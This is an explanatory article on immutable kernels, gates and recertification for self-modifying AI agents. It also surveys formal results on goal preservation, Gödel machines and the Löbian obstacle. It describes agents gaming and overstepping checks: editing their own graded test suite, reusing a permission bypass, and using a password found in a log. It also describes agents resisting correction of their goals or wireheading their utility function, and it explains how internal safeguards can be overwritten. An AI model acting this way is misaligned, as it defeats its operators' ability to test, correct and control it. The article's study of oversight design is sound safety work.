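# Immutable kernels and recertification requirements for self-modifying AI agents

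## What an immutable kernel and recertification are

An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program, called the harness, runs in a loop. The harness assembles the model's prompt, carries out the model's tool calls, records the results and calls the model again. Some agents can edit their own harness, and a few can retrain their own model. Researchers have proposed two constraints on such agents. An immutable kernel is the part of the system that the agent cannot write to and that controls which actions and changes take effect. A recertification requirement is a rule that a changed or more capable agent must be tested and approved again before it runs. Both constraints are based on a common view that self-modification is the riskiest thing an agent can do, because a change to the agent affects everything it does afterwards.

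Combining an immutable kernel with recertification is a design pattern, not a standard. Its parts come from computer security, operating systems, software change control and safety regulation, and the terms vary by author. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with an "immutable kernel" beside an editable "genome" of prompts, tools, skills and notes. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar split into a general-purpose agent runtime but uses the terms protected mechanisms and guardian. Other names for recertification include revalidation, reauthorization and certificate renewal. Three plain terms cover most of this vocabulary. The mutable part is everything the agent may change about itself, the gate is the step at which the system accepts or refuses a proposed change, and the verifier is whatever supplies the verdict, which may be a program,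 a proof checker, a model or a person.

### What an agent can change about itself

Self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to a part of itself that shapes its later behaviour. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts a change only if a later run loads it. Appending to a log or compressing a long conversation by fixed rules does not count, but changing the rule for what to remember does. An agent therefore modifies itself if it adds a reminder to check a file twice to its standing instructions, but not if it only reminds itself during a task.

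The things an agent might change run roughly from shallow to deep:

| Layer | What changes | Example in a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Standing instructions the model reads on each call | A new line on how to describe a patch |
| Memory and skills | Stored facts, past cases, reusable procedures | A note that one library's tests fail at random |
| Tools | Programs the model can call | A script that searches the repository |
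| Harness code | The loop itself: what enters the prompt, when to retry, when to stop | A higher limit on failed attempts |
| Weights | The model's learned numerical parameters | Further training on the agent's own patches |
| Evaluator or update procedure | The tests that judge changes and the method that produces them | A lower pass mark for new versions |

A layer's depth here depends mostly on how hard changes to it are to see and undo. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, illustrates this by scoring each layer from 0 to 1, using numbers chosen by hand rather than measured. An agent's written self-description gets 1.00 for observability and 0.95 for reversibility, memory gets 0.55 and 0.35, and weights get 0.15 and 0.10. The paper then calculates a "governance load" by multiplying a layer's rate of change by its influence on behaviour and its irreversibility, and dividing by its observability.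 The load is 0.02 for the self-description, 0.61 for memory and 0.90 for weights. Although the numbers are only illustrative, the reason for treating weights separately is sound, because editing a prompt changes an instruction, while editing weights changes "the interpreter of the instruction".

A change to one layer can also affect another. Tallam gave an agent running GPT-4.1-mini a self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers, let it store memories under that description, and then restored the original cautious text. A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers to five higher-stakes tasks showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 under the original description, 7.0 with the edited text and its memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. About two-thirds of the shift (3.4 of 5.0 points, or 0.68) therefore remained after the original text was restored. Five tasks and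 one model family are too few to establish the size of the effect, but they show that restoring an old prompt does not necessarily restore the agent's old behaviour.

Researchers do not agree on the order of the layers. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) places weights above harness code and treats the code as the most fundamental layer. The disagreement seems to be about how to define depth. Weights are harder to inspect than code, but the code that runs the loop may affect more of the rest of the system.

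In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a better approach, sorting changes by role. They imagine a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches and might respond in three ways. It could add an instruction to run the tests, which changes how it does its tasks. It could change the rule that selects examples for its own training, which changes how it learns. Or it could replace the procedure that revises such rules, for example by searching over several candidate rules instead of adjusting one rule based on failure counts. That last change governs every later change, and Pu and colleagues hold that it also requires reassessing the evaluations and safeguards on later updates. Any of the three might be a few lines of text, so an operator who classifies edits by file type will misclassify some of them. In all three cases,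 the criteria for accepting a change stay fixed from outside the agent, and the kernel's function is to keep them that way.

### The reference monitor and the kernel

The idea of a small protected part that checks everything else is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders out, but did nothing about legitimate users who could write and run arbitrary programs and might use them to alter the operating system that enforced the rules. A self-modifying agent is in much the same position. It has an account, it writes and runs code, and unless someone arranges otherwise, the software that restrains it is stored in files it could change.

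Anderson's answer was the reference monitor: a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as read, write or execute in the cells. The software that does the checking is the security kernel. Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism:

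- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that the user can alter gives no protection.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Honeywell's GCOS III operating system, one of Anderson's examples, met none of the requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory, but programs called the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that check suspended. The supervisor did not qualify as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Penetration exercises against the system had also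 succeeded.

A kernel for an AI agent must meet these requirements and also control which version of the agent runs next, whereas Anderson's monitor controlled only access. In the design of Krentsel and colleagues, the agent can propose changes to its own harness code but cannot activate them. It freely edits a copy of the code and then requests a replacement. A guardian outside the editable part evaluates the copy and returns 1 to make it the running version or 0 to keep the old one.

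Ganesan puts whatever the agent may legitimately want to change in the mutable part and keeps whatever would let it change its own grade in the kernel. The kernel therefore holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the archive of versions and the spending limits. Wei and colleagues draw the line in nearly the same place. Their agent may revise its internal critics and provisional checks, but not the final assessment or the records that determine its result. Krentsel and colleagues also protect the agent's credentials and its execution history, which the agent's activity can only add to. Each protected item adds code that someone has to verify, which makes Anderson's demand for smallness harder to meet. Exo's core is about 20,000 lines, compared with about 1,000 for the policy the agent starts with.

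An immutable kernel is one that the agent cannot change, though its operators can. The operator of the Infinity Machine fixed kernel bugs by hand and three times wrote new search strategies for it, which counted as kernel changes under the project's rules. *Ouroboros* (2026), on a coding agent that develops itself, places the operator's power to shut down, roll back or replace the agent above anything the agent may rewrite. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) describes a safety core that can be changed only with a genuine operator token. A kernel that nobody could repair would be worse, since its bugs would be permanent, but allowing repairs means that an attacker with the operator's keys could change the kernel. Anderson's scheme similarly depended on conditions it did not cover: correct identification of every user, secure premises and communication lines, and working hardware.

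### The four parts of recertification

A certificate is a record that a given version passed given checks under given conditions. Anderson used "certify" to mean "be convinced", which required proving the security model sound and then showing that each system built from it conformed to the model. For AI agents, a certificate usually provides weaker assurance. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a certificate as a recorded pass on a test suite and state explicitly that it is not a formal proof.

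A recertification rule has to specify what the certificate covers, which events require a new test, who judges, and what runs in the meantime.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certificates that cap how independently an agent may operate. Each certificate applies to a particular combination of model, prompts and tools in a particular operating environment. Adding a tool that can alter a database may void it, and so may moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a narrower certificate that a machine can check. It contains a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the agent's list of skills, and the agent has access only while the hash of its current list matches. Any change to a skill breaks the match, but changes to memories and preferences do not. This exclusion keeps the scheme practical but looks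 risky given Tallam's result, in which memory preserved most of a behavioural shift after the visible text had returned to normal.

The **trigger** is the event that forces a new test. For robots and other embodied systems, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists fine-tuning, dependency updates, changed tools, new tasks or users, incidents and newly discovered hazards. It does not require complete recertification after every observation. A minor change may need only targeted regression tests, which check that old abilities still work, while a change to core behaviour or physical authority may call for a new evaluation of the whole system. If an agent edits its prompt every hour, the amount of testing has to depend in some way on the size of the change. But somebody then has to decide which changes are minor, and the rule gives little protection if the agent decides.

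A trigger can also come from outside the agent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies. For example, a trading agent may have passed its tests under stated assumptions about volatility and liquidity. After a severe market disruption, its model, tools and credentials are unchanged and the test results are still valid, but they no longer apply to the current market. Shajari proposes that the system record which evidence each permission depends on and re-examine only the permissions that the change could affect.

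**Judge.** In the autonomy-certificate proposal, the judge is a third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit evaluator METR or a private company. It runs its own private evaluations on the agent and checks the results against a written case from the developer. Renewal repeats the procedure, but is faster for minor updates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a human reviewer approve each new skill after sandbox tests, before it enters the production library. Ganesan's gate is mostly a program, which is fast enough to run inside the improvement loop. An outside body is too slow for that, but harder for a developer to pressure. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) raises the question of who may change the safety boundary itself over many generations. With an immutable kernel, anyone the operator authorises may change it, except the agent.

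Zhang, Wang and colleagues distinguish four responses when every candidate fails: keep the current version running, restore the original one, roll back to a stored version that passes the current checks, or pause until something passes. The current version may be among those that just failed, so keeping it running isn't necessarily the cautious choice. Having passed once doesn't make a stored version safer, because the tests it passed may be out of date.

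Shajari adds a middle option, letting the agent continue with less authority. The trading agent might face lower position limits, need human approval for its orders, or only make recommendations. To deal with orders already in the queue, each approval carries the number of the authority state under which the system issued it, so an order approved under state 41 fails at execution once state 42 is in force. A system is fail-closed if it refuses an action whenever the check on it is missing, broken or unreadable.

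### How each constraint depends on the other

The kernel prevents an agent from rewriting its own tests. If the agent could rewrite them, passing them would give the operator no information, however strict the recertification rule. The tests also determine which changes the kernel lets through. Exo's default guardian checks only that the new code builds, so any harness that builds would become active even if the kernel's boundary were perfect. Krentsel and colleagues leave stronger checks, such as review by a second model or trials in a copied environment, to future guardians.

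Ganesan's gate has more requirements. A proposal may change at most twelve files, all in the mutable part, and must leave every kernel file identical byte for byte. The kernel then grades the candidate on two sets of tasks, one of them held out. It accepts the candidate only if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost stays within 1.5 times that of the current version. A person reviews any gain above 0.3, because so large a jump might be an error or a trick. These thresholds concern only performance and cost, so they would catch an unsafe change only if the graded tasks happened to test safety.

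### One agent, three proposals

In a hypothetical example of the two constraints working together, a company runs a coding agent that fixes bugs. The kernel holds the gate, the stored versions, the deployment credentials and a graded suite of 200 tasks that the agent can run but not edit. The agent must fix a bug in 180 of the tasks, and the other 20 test whether it stays within its permissions. The current version fixes 150 of the 180 bugs and passes all 20 permission tests, and its certificate lists a fingerprint of every file in the mutable part.

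The agent first proposes adding a line to its prompt that tells it to search for every place that calls a function before editing that function. It writes the line into a draft copy of itself. The kernel compares the draft with the running version and finds one changed file, in the mutable part. The changed fingerprint triggers recertification. The company's rule classes prompt edits as minor, so the gate runs a sample of 60 bug fixes along with all 20 permission tests. The draft fixes 53 of the 60, where the old version fixed 50, and passes every permission test. The gate accepts the draft, and the kernel stores the old version, issues a new certificate and activates the draft, all without human involvement. A line telling the agent to merge its patches without asking would have gone through the same process, and only the permission tests could have stopped it, which is a good reason to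 run all 20 even for a one-line edit.

Next the agent proposes to edit the graded suite, because it has failed one task nine times and concluded that the test is wrong. The kernel blocks the write and logs the attempt. The gate never scores this proposal, since a score from a suite the agent had edited would be meaningless. The agent may well be right, as test suites do contain mistakes, so it can file a report and let an engineer decide. If the engineer corrects the test, that counts as the operator changing the kernel. The running version then has to be tested on the corrected suite, because its certificate records a pass on the old one. The agent can still write any tests it likes in its own workspace, but they don't count at the gate.

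The last proposed change is a weight update. The agent has trained a small set of additional weights on 3,000 of its own accepted patches. Nobody can read this change line by line, and the kernel can confirm little more than that the file is new and came from a permitted training job. Under the company's rule, new weights trigger the full suite and a human review. The candidate fixes 171 bugs but passes only 17 of the 20 permission tests, because in the other three it used a password it had found in a log file. The gate rejects it before human review. If the version using the old weights passed the corrected suite, it keeps running. If it failed, the agent stops until some version passes. Without the permission tests, the gate would have sent the reviewer a candidate with 21 more fixes and no recorded fault. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises production systems to treat weight-level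 self-modification as out of scope, and a kernel can enforce that with a single rule that denies the agent write access to the weights.

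## Formal arguments about agents that can rewrite themselves

The argument for ranking self-modification as an agent's riskiest operation is that it changes the agent itself, while most other actions, such as sending a message, editing a customer's file or spending money, change something outside the agent. Most of the theory is about whether a sufficiently rational agent could safely be allowed to modify itself despite that risk.

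### Why self-modification ranks as the riskiest operation

One reason is that a self-modifying agent can retain a mistake and repeat it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that find the same way to bypass a permission. One uses it once and saves nothing. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high task score with it and applies it in later jobs. A model trained on the records of those jobs may also learn it.

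A self-modifying agent can also change the instructions and code that determine its later actions. If it deletes the wrong file, those instructions and code are still intact, and the agent may use them to catch the error on its next pass. But if it rewrites the instructions badly, it damages what it would have used to catch the error.

The agent may also be able to modify its evaluator. In Gong and colleagues' description of self-improvement, an updater generates candidate changes in each round, an evaluator selects one, and the system commits it. An evaluator that rewards finished tasks without penalizing permission violations will keep selecting unsafe candidates. If the agent then revises the evaluator using outputs that the evaluator itself selected, this flaw can get worse each round.

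The last reason is that a self-edit changes the agent that was tested, whereas an ordinary action, even a harmful one, does not. How much of the earlier test record still applies to the new version depends on what the edit changed.

A rival view holds that the category matters less than how much a particular edit covers, how long it lasts and how easily someone can undo it. Gong and colleagues themselves lean toward this view. They classify self-improvement by persistence, mutable scope (what the system may change) and loop closure (how much of the cycle runs without outside intervention). One can increase without the others, and they write that "persistent change is not necessarily unsafe".

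Ranking self-modification as riskier than other actions makes more sense as a claim about permissions than about individual acts. An agent that adds "run the tests before submitting" to its prompt has modified itself, but an engineer can delete the line. Deleting a company's only backup is irreversible, though it involves no self-modification. Permission to delete backups allows one kind of damage, while permission to self-modify allows whatever the modified agent would do with all its other permissions, including deleting backups. The damage stays within those other permissions if the credentials and access rules sit outside the part the agent can modify. The ranking is therefore strongest where the agent can change its evaluator, its update procedure or its own access.

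Tallam's governance load is a numerical version of the rival view. Any such scale is difficult to use because somebody has to work out an edit's scope and reversibility before the edit takes effect. This is easy for one line of a prompt but mostly guesswork for new weights. It seems sensible to treat an edit as high-risk by default until someone other than the agent has classified it. This default doesn't depend on the claim that every self-modification is worse than every other act.

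### Whether a rational agent would protect its own goals

A capable agent might itself be the best safeguard against changes to its goal, because a future version with a different goal would achieve less of the current one. On these grounds, Omohundro (2007) predicted in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to how good an outcome is. Omohundro called this kind of tendency a drive, meaning that it appears unless designers explicitly counteract it, though he allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions.

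Hibbard formalized the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases value, and it will not choose to modify its utility function. Also in 2011, Orseau and Ring modelled agents whose actions can replace their own program. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues continued this work and asked when goal preservation fails.

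At every step in their model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy that will choose its next action. A policy is a rule that maps everything the agent has seen so far to what it does next. The agent can switch to any policy that has a name, such as any policy a computer program can express. In a second version, it chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less by multiplying utility k steps ahead by γ to the power k, so the agent's total discounted utility is at most 1/(1−γ).

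The result depends on the agent's value function, which estimates the total utility still to come. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways of writing it:

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy assumed to act in the future | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | Encourages it | An agent that cares only about its own survival |
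| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Indifferent to it | Accidental self-damage |
| Realistic | The current one | The future one | Discourages it | Resistance to correction |

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose γ is 0.9, so the maximum value is 10, and honest play earns 0.3 per step, worth 3 in total.

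For the hedonistic agent, the command is worth the full 10, because the new function will score everything that follows. Everitt and colleagues prove that setting the utility function to a constant 1 is always optimal for such an agent. Afterwards it may play terrible chess, and in the worst case it works only to stop anyone from restoring the old function. The ignorant agent scores the future with its current function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing the moves, even if it installs a new one. Running the command and leaving it alone are therefore both worth 3, so the agent may run it by accident. The realistic agent also uses its current function, but it expects the new policy to choose the moves. That policy gains nothing by playing well. If it would bring in 0.05 per step, running the command is worth 0.5 and leaving it alone is worth 3, so the agent leaves it alone.

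The theorem about realistic agents generalises this. If the first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then every policy the agent switches to also acts optimally by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose an optimal policy installed a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent's beliefs give every possible observation a nonzero probability, so installing that successor would have a lower expected value than carrying on unchanged, which contradicts the assumption that the installing policy was optimal. The same reasoning applies to each later successor. The theorem does not require a penalty for self-modification, so the agent remains free to make harmless changes such as speeding up its own code.

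Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, since the realistic value function is the measure of good performance. The agent must also know which of its actions modify it. The theorem covers only changes to the agent, so it does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the chessboard program to make it report wins that never happened.

The realistic agent has another problem that matters more to an operator. If the designers got the utility function wrong and try to change it, the agent will resist for the same reason that it refuses to change the function itself. If they intended the function to improve as the agent learned what people want, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, which means deliberately trying uncertain actions, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

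So the objection from goal preservation holds only for an agent that foresees the effects of its changes, judges them by its present goals, optimises perfectly and started with the right goals. A language-model agent has no explicit utility function for the theorem to apply to, and whether it vets its own edits in a similar way is an empirical question. If an agent met the first three conditions but started with the wrong goals, the case for a kernel would be strong, because the agent would have a reason to disable whatever its operators use to correct it.

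### How small errors compound

Perfect optimisation is the least realistic of these conditions. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model and dropped it. They define an ε-optimizer as an agent whose choice is worth at most ε less than the best available choice. An agent that starts out as an ε-optimizer and can modify itself may, by step t, be losing as much as

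min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) )

in expected future utility. The second term is simply everything there is to lose.

The bound follows from discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1. The agent's total loss as seen from step 1 is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε divided by γ^(t−1). An agent that discounts the future can therefore accept a disastrous successor if the disaster is far enough away. Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent whose loss comes within a factor of γ of the bound, so the bound can't be tightened by more than that factor.

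If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum value of 10, the permitted loss grows from 0.1 at the first step to about 0.29 at step 11 and about 1.0 at step 23, and reaches the full 10 by step 45. If γ is 0.99 and the initial error is again 1% of the maximum, the bound reaches total loss at step 460, so heavier discounting allows a faster decline.

A perfect optimiser with a small error in its goals or knowledge has a bounded loss. If its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1−γ), however long it runs. With an error of 0.01 and γ at 0.9, that is 0.2 out of 10. A similar fixed bound applies if it has slightly wrong beliefs about the world or too short a time horizon. Such an agent always chooses what it judges best, so it never installs a successor that it judges to be worse. The contrast with errors in optimisation suggests that a small flaw in how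 an agent makes decisions is more dangerous under self-modification than a small flaw in its goals, although even the bounded loss may be more than an operator can accept.

The growing bound applies to an average over possible histories, so it can permit total failure in a rare one. In the example with γ at 0.9, the agent could install a policy that fails completely after an event with a 1% chance of occurring. The failure would lose 9 out of 10 units, but the expected loss is only 0.09, within the allowance of 0.1. An operator who tried the new version a few times would probably not see the event.

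These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will decline this way. Someone who values the future as little as the discount factor implies loses at most ε. The decline matters to people who care about the later steps for their own sake and used discounting only to keep the computation manageable. In the model, the agent has unlimited power to modify itself, and there is no mechanism for operators to correct it.

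The theorem assumes that the agent is an ε-optimizer at the start but assumes nothing about later versions, which recertification could check. If a check at step 45 established that the version then running was also an ε-optimizer, the loss from that point on would again be at most ε, by definition. This is an argument for testing after changes rather than only once, though no practical test covers every possible history, and later results show statistical limits on what repeated testing can establish.

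All these models treat self-modification as a separate, labelled kind of action. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object to the underlying assumption that an agent is separate from the environment it acts on. A real agent is part of its environment, with no clean boundary between the two. It can change itself by persuading an operator to adjust its settings, exploiting a bug, or leaving a file that a later training run will pick up. A rule that covers only declared self-edits will miss these routes.

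### The Gödel machine

Another response is to let the agent rewrite anything, but only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical machine that works this way. It operates as follows:

1. The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the machine's own initial code and its utility function.
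2. The proof searcher runs short programs called proof techniques. They can add an axiom to the current proof, apply a rule of inference, or record an observed part of memory as a theorem. No instruction can insert an invalid line, which makes verifying the proof trivial.
3. A proof technique also writes a candidate program, called *switchprog*, that would rewrite the machine's code.
4. An instruction called *check()* tests whether the proof has reached its target: a theorem that running *switchprog* at a stated time has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is and continuing the search.
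5. If it has, and the stated time has not yet passed, the machine hands control to *switchprog*. That program may rewrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the memory that holds inputs. The problem solver, the proof searcher and the axioms are all open to change.

The search divides running time among proof techniques according to a prior probability assigned to each. In phase i, each technique whose probability P is at least 2^(−i) may run for up to 2^i × P steps. A technique with probability 1/8 therefore gets 1 step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. This schedule runs short techniques early while ensuring that long ones eventually run too.

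Schmidhuber proves that, given a consistent set of axioms, the machine will not adopt the first small improvement it can prove if that means missing a better one. The alternative to switching now is to go on searching, and the value of searching already includes every better rewrite that the search would find later. A proof that switching now is worth more than continuing therefore compares the candidate with all of those rewrites at once. Schmidhuber uses the same reasoning to address the worry that a later self-change might be destructive, because the utility in the target theorem covers everything that follows from the first change, including further changes.

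In the terms used for kernels, *check()* is the gate and the certificate is a formal proof. The machine recertifies itself before every change, but it has no immutable kernel, and Schmidhuber considers that absence essential. He says the optimality argument requires that "there is no unmodifiable software at all", because a fixed proof searcher could never remove its own inefficiencies. The machine may even replace its utility function if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one.

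The guarantee depends on the axioms and utility function that people write. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, the proof applies to an environment other than the real one. The guarantee also doesn't protect a safety rule that appears in the code but not in the utility function. If an engineer adds a spending limit to the initial software but the utility function rewards only completed work, the machine will delete the limit once it proves that doing so leads to more completed work. Schmidhuber notes that in a world where repeating one rewarding action is optimal, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

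Its other limit is that it ignores any improvement it cannot prove within its time and memory. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on self-referential introspection, derive a general form of this limit from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide a nontrivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. It follows that no procedure can decide, for every possible successor, whether it reaches a given level of performance. Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. He expects the machine to find useful proofs about modest changes. For example, doubling the speed of one subroutine in the proof searcher may be easy to justify without calculating the exact utility of anything. Zhang and colleagues make the question decidable by restricting their evaluator to a limited number of simulated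 steps, but a change whose harm appears after those steps would pass.

### The Löbian obstacle

Proof-based self-modification has a more specific difficulty when the successor also relies on proofs. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and it is considering replacing itself with a faster version that follows the same rule in the same system. The agent cannot check each of the successor's future actions in advance, because the successor is useful for situations the original has not worked through. It needs a general argument that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will take an action only if T proves that action safe.

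The agent cannot, in general, justify the word "therefore" inside T. To do so, it would need T to prove, for each action, that if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T can already prove φ. So the agent can justify the step only for actions it could already prove safe, one at a time. If T proved the general principle, it would also prove it for the statement 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. Although the agent relies on T every time it acts, it cannot show in T that a successor relying on T would be safe.

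A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found that the most straightforward way of formalising such agents leads directly to a problem they named the Löbian obstacle.

The simplest remedy is to give the successor a weaker system. If the original agent reasons in a stronger system that can prove T sound, it can approve a successor that uses T. That successor needs a still weaker system for its own successor, so a chain of ten systems allows only nine replacements. Each generation can also prove less than the one before.

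Loosening the standard of trust creates a different problem. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows in one logical model that naive approaches either block obviously safe rewrites or permit the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, an agent must press a button at some point, no matter when. It reasons that its successor will make sure this happens, so it need not press the button now. Each successor reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button, although each had a justification for waiting. The paper offers partial solutions and argues that the problem extends beyond its model.

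Other proposals require less than certainty. An agent can assign probabilities to statements about its own reasoning and trust itself up to a small error, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a partial way around the obstacle. Their own construction requires an agent to trust its successor only approximately and over a limited number of steps. The discussion site LessWrong's index of posts on *Tiling Agents* lists further attempts, including "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard" (2018). In November 2024, Demski was still recruiting people to work on the problem. A commenter on his post, *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), preferred research that assumes a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning system that stays the same while the rest becomes very capable.

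The obstacle makes an agent refuse good changes, not accept bad ones. A Gödel machine can probably approve far fewer rewrites than the optimality theorem might suggest, because approving a new proof searcher that uses the same axioms requires the same blocked inference. An immutable kernel largely avoids this problem because the agent does not have to prove that the kernel's verifier is sound. The operators have already decided to trust it on other grounds, such as its small size, its review history or a proof in a stronger system. People have to judge soundness again only when somebody wants to replace the verifier.

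### Why a rule inside a rewritable program is not a hard rule

Zhang and colleagues also give a formal reason for putting protections where the agent can't change them. In a corollary titled "No internal hard invariants", they state that if a program can rewrite all of its own source code, neither a safety rule written in that code nor the code that enforces it is structurally guaranteed to survive.

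The program they analyse contains a description of its own code and an engine that reads the description, simulates the program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version. They call this engine the kernel, but it is part of the writable code, so the program can change it, unlike an immutable kernel. They first prove that such a program can reach any source code in a finite number of steps. In the proof, the program tries possible contents for its data region until the region holds the target code, then outputs that code as the next version in a final step.

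Replacing the engine takes more care because the engine carries out the modifications. The program first writes a new engine into the data region, where it does nothing. It then changes the pointer that determines where execution starts, so that the new engine takes over at the next stage. The program can then overwrite the old engine, which is now inactive. The program works at every stage, and no part of the original is left at the end.

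It follows that some sequence of changes rewrites the region that holds the safety rule. An evaluator that vetoes such changes offers only what Zhang and colleagues call soft protection, because its code is also writable and some other sequence removes it first. Unconditional protection therefore requires a boundary that the program cannot write to, such as external software, hardware or an institution. The same holds for a Gödel machine. Its axioms are part of its rewritable code, so they survive only as long as the machine has no proof that changing them would be better.

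The result depends on several assumptions:

- The program can recover its complete source code and compute where each region begins and ends.
- At each stage it outputs a complete new version, which then runs in its place.
- It can change any region, including the engine, the evaluator and the procedure for making changes.
- The proof is free to choose the modification procedure, and it uses an evaluator that accepts everything.

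The last assumption limits the conclusion most. A particular program with its own modification procedure and a strict evaluator may never change the safety rule. The corollary describes what an agent can reach, but doesn't give the probability that it will get there. It also nearly restates its premise, since a program that can write anywhere can overwrite the rule. Its useful point is about evaluators, since adding more internal checks, each protecting the one before it, never produces a hard guarantee.

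Current agents generally don't meet the assumptions. An agent that edits its orchestration code but calls a fixed model cannot rewrite all of itself, and Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have the complete access to themselves that the proof requires. The security of a rule in a partly rewritable agent depends on whether the agent can change the rule, its enforcement or anything they depend on. For example, a rule in a protected file is no safer than one in the prompt if the agent can edit the program that reads the file.

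The corollary also does not show that an external boundary is sufficient. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a human veto and periodic outside audits should control self-modification, and that the equipment for both should be physically and administratively beyond the agent's reach. But an agent that cannot change the boundary may still influence the people who can, so Demski and Garrabrant's point about agents that are part of their environment applies here too.

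### The cost of fixing an agent's values

These arguments all assume that what is being protected is worth protecting. *Boundary Conditions for Self‑Modification* (2025), a self-published philosophical post, disputes this and rejects the idea that change is itself the danger. It argues that fixing an agent's values also fixes any errors in them, and that an agent that cannot revise its beliefs and goals accumulates contradictions and fails to take in new evidence.

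Under the post's proposal, an agent could make any change to its strategies, values, world-model and hardware except one that destroys its capacity for reflective choice. That capacity includes a continuous self, the ability to compare alternative futures as its own, and the ability to revise its preferences. The post argues that a reflective agent cannot coherently choose to destroy this capacity, so no external prohibition is necessary.

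This last claim is weak because a flawed agent can still perform an incoherent act. Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent needs no coherent reason to damage itself, because it does not count the damage as a loss, and the ε-optimizers of Tětek and colleagues can deteriorate through choices that each look nearly optimal. The post also gives an operator no way to tell whether an agent's new values are a correction or a new mistake.

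The complaint about frozen error is much stronger, and it agrees with the formal results. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent preserves a badly specified utility function as faithfully as a good one. An immutable kernel partly avoids this problem because its operators can still correct it, so an error lasts only until someone notices and repairs it. Until then, the error can affect which versions of the agent are selected. Gong and colleagues point out that a fixed but biased evaluator can distort selection, just as a drifting one can. If a protected test suite gives higher marks for finishing quickly than for asking permission, each round of recertification favours the versions that ask permission least.

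## Theorems on how many changes a test can safely approve

Few real gates can require a proof, as the Gödel machine does. Most run a test instead, and tests are sometimes wrong. Several theorems establish how many changes such a gate can safely approve as its errors accumulate. The number depends largely on how much evidence the gate collects about each change.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

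A perfect gate would take any proposed version of an agent and correctly decide whether it is safe. Rice's theorem, introduced earlier with the Gödel machine, rules this out. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that the theorem covers safety because safety depends on how a system behaves, not on how its code is written.

To see why, suppose a checker could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones. For any program H, we could build a new program that runs H and then deletes a company's database. If a program that runs forever without touching anything counts as safe, the new program is unsafe exactly when H finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

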